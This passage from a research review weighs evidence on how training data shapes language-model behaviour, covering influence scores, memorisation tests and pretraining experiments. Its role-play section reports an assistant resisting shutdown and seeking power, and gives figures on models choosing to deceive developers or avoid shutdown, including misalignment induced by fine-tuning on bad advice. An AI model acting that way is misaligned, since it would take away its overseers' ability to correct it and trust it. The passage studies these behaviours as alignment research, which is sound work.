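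The largest model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was slightly smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 study, so their results do not show what happens between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They compared the influence of individual examples across model sizes only in image classifiers. Influence estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted a large ImageNet model's outputs almost as well as estimates from the large model itself (an LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). Both LDS values are so low that the two sets of estimates could share the same errors.

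*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* gives another reason to doubt that influence simply shifts from shared words to shared themes as models grow. Its models were far smaller than any in the 2023 study, yet the influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in vocabulary to the test sentences as random ones were. The smaller-model study averaged influence over many test pairs and examined thousands of sentences, while the 2023 study examined the top few passages for one reply at a time. Some of the word matching in the 2023 study's smallest model may therefore come from noise at the top of the rankings.

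The only evidence for the claim that influence becomes more abstract with scale comes from similar methods. A test would require training models of several sizes with and without passages that share a theme but few words with a query, then measuring whether omitting those passages hurts the larger models' performance on the query more.

#### Abstraction in the middle layers

Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence on the related claim that the most abstract influence is in the middle layers. They tracked how highly 12-layer models ranked the correct answer at each layer when applying a family relation to new names. In models that had learned the general rule, the answer's rank improved sharply from about layer 5 and kept improving. In a model that had not learned the rule, the rank began to improve only at about layer 8 and then got worse in the last two layers.

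This evidence does not depend on influence scores, and it suggests that the middle layers matter for general rules. But it shows where an answer becomes detectable in a finished model, not where a training passage changed the weights. No one has tested whether the abstract influence is concentrated in the middle layers.

### Role-play as imitation

The 2023 study concluded that the assistant resisted shutdown and sought power because it was imitating stories and essays about AI. If so, changing the amount of such text in pretraining should change how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant.

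Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human intelligences such as Hal, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Two more models used the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. In these documents, AI systems faced difficult choices and acted well for one model and badly for the other.

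The researchers then described a scenario to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some of the questions had synthetic documents about similar scenarios, and others had none. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
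|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often, as the imitation account predicts. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios the added documents did not cover.

The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. The model's score rose from 45% to 51%, which may show the loss of a slight preference for good behaviour more than the adoption of a villain's character. The score did not rise on questions without matching documents.

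After chat training, the models did not simply imitate what their pretraining data covered most. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training in conversation and safety. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on more text about aligned AI. But the model pretrained on more text about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

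Such behaviour can also come from text that is not about AI. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The original model gave aligned answers to more than 95% of the test questions. After fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, including to questions about its persona and worldview. The wrong advice may have brought out a character the model had learned from stories in pretraining, or it may have produced a general tendency to be harmful. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

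None of this rules out planning. The test could not detect an ability to plan, because choosing between two ready-made actions does not require devising a plan. The synthetic documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. A model could have learned those reasons as goals and applied them to new scenarios, which would produce the same improvement as imitating a well-behaved character. Separating planning from imitation would require longer tasks in which success depends on steps that no training document describes.

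Intervention experiments support the claim that text about AI affects how a model acts as an AI assistant. The further claim that the assistant's replies in 2023 involved no planning is untested.

### Diffuse influence and copying

Grosse and colleagues also concluded that the influence on a typical reply is spread over many training sequences and that the assistant rarely copies its training text. The two claims need separate evidence, because the influence on a reply copied from text repeated throughout the training data would also be spread over many sequences.

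Ruis and colleagues found that influence followed the same kind of power law in both of their models. They had expected factual answers to depend on a few documents and reasoning to depend on many. But in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence on reasoning than on facts. They suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but warn that the difference could be noise. For the reasoning problem with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the problem.

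The retraining experiment in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* is more direct, though it concerns only grammar. Sentences containing the construction being tested made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 constructions. The damage from removing indirect evidence therefore shows that a large and varied group of sentences matters. The experiment does not rule out that a small group caused much of the damage, because the researchers did not test removing only the top ten or hundred sentences.

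Like the Copenhagen group's own results, experiments that remove facts from the training data suggest that factual answers draw on more than the sentences that state them. *Under the Influence* summarises several of these experiments. Two found that a model learns a fact less well when researchers remove or anonymise the names involved, so at least part of its knowledge comes from identifiable text. But one of the two also found that sentences naming both entities do not fully explain what a model learns. In a third, models could recall some facts even when the training data contained no matching sentence, which the researchers attributed to good guesses and to related facts.

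#### What memorisation tests measure

Researchers can test for memorisation without influence scores by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking how the model continues it. The 2023 study did this with a few famous quotations.

Calderon and colleagues used a version that checks for facts instead of exact wording. They gave each model roughly the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, stopping just before a name, date or other detail that was hard to guess. They asked the model to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing detail. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had retained 95% to 98% of the facts. Even for the least-visited fifth of the articles, Gemini 3 Pro had retained 94.5%.

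Large models evidently store a great deal of specific information from their training text. This is consistent with the 2023 study, which found little copying of sentences in ordinary conversation. A model can store an article's facts without repeating its wording, and it can be capable of reproducing a passage without doing so when a user asks for advice. A lack of visible copying is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised little.

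Researchers could test the claim about ordinary replies by taking a representative sample of an assistant's replies, instead of hand-picked ones, and searching the whole training set for long matching passages. An exact search would still miss close paraphrases.

Intervention experiments support the claim that many training sentences contribute to what a model learns about grammar. For the conversations and reasoning problems in the influence studies, only similar methods support the claim that influence is spread across many training examples. Only the study's own searches have tested the claim that assistants rarely copy training text in ordinary replies.
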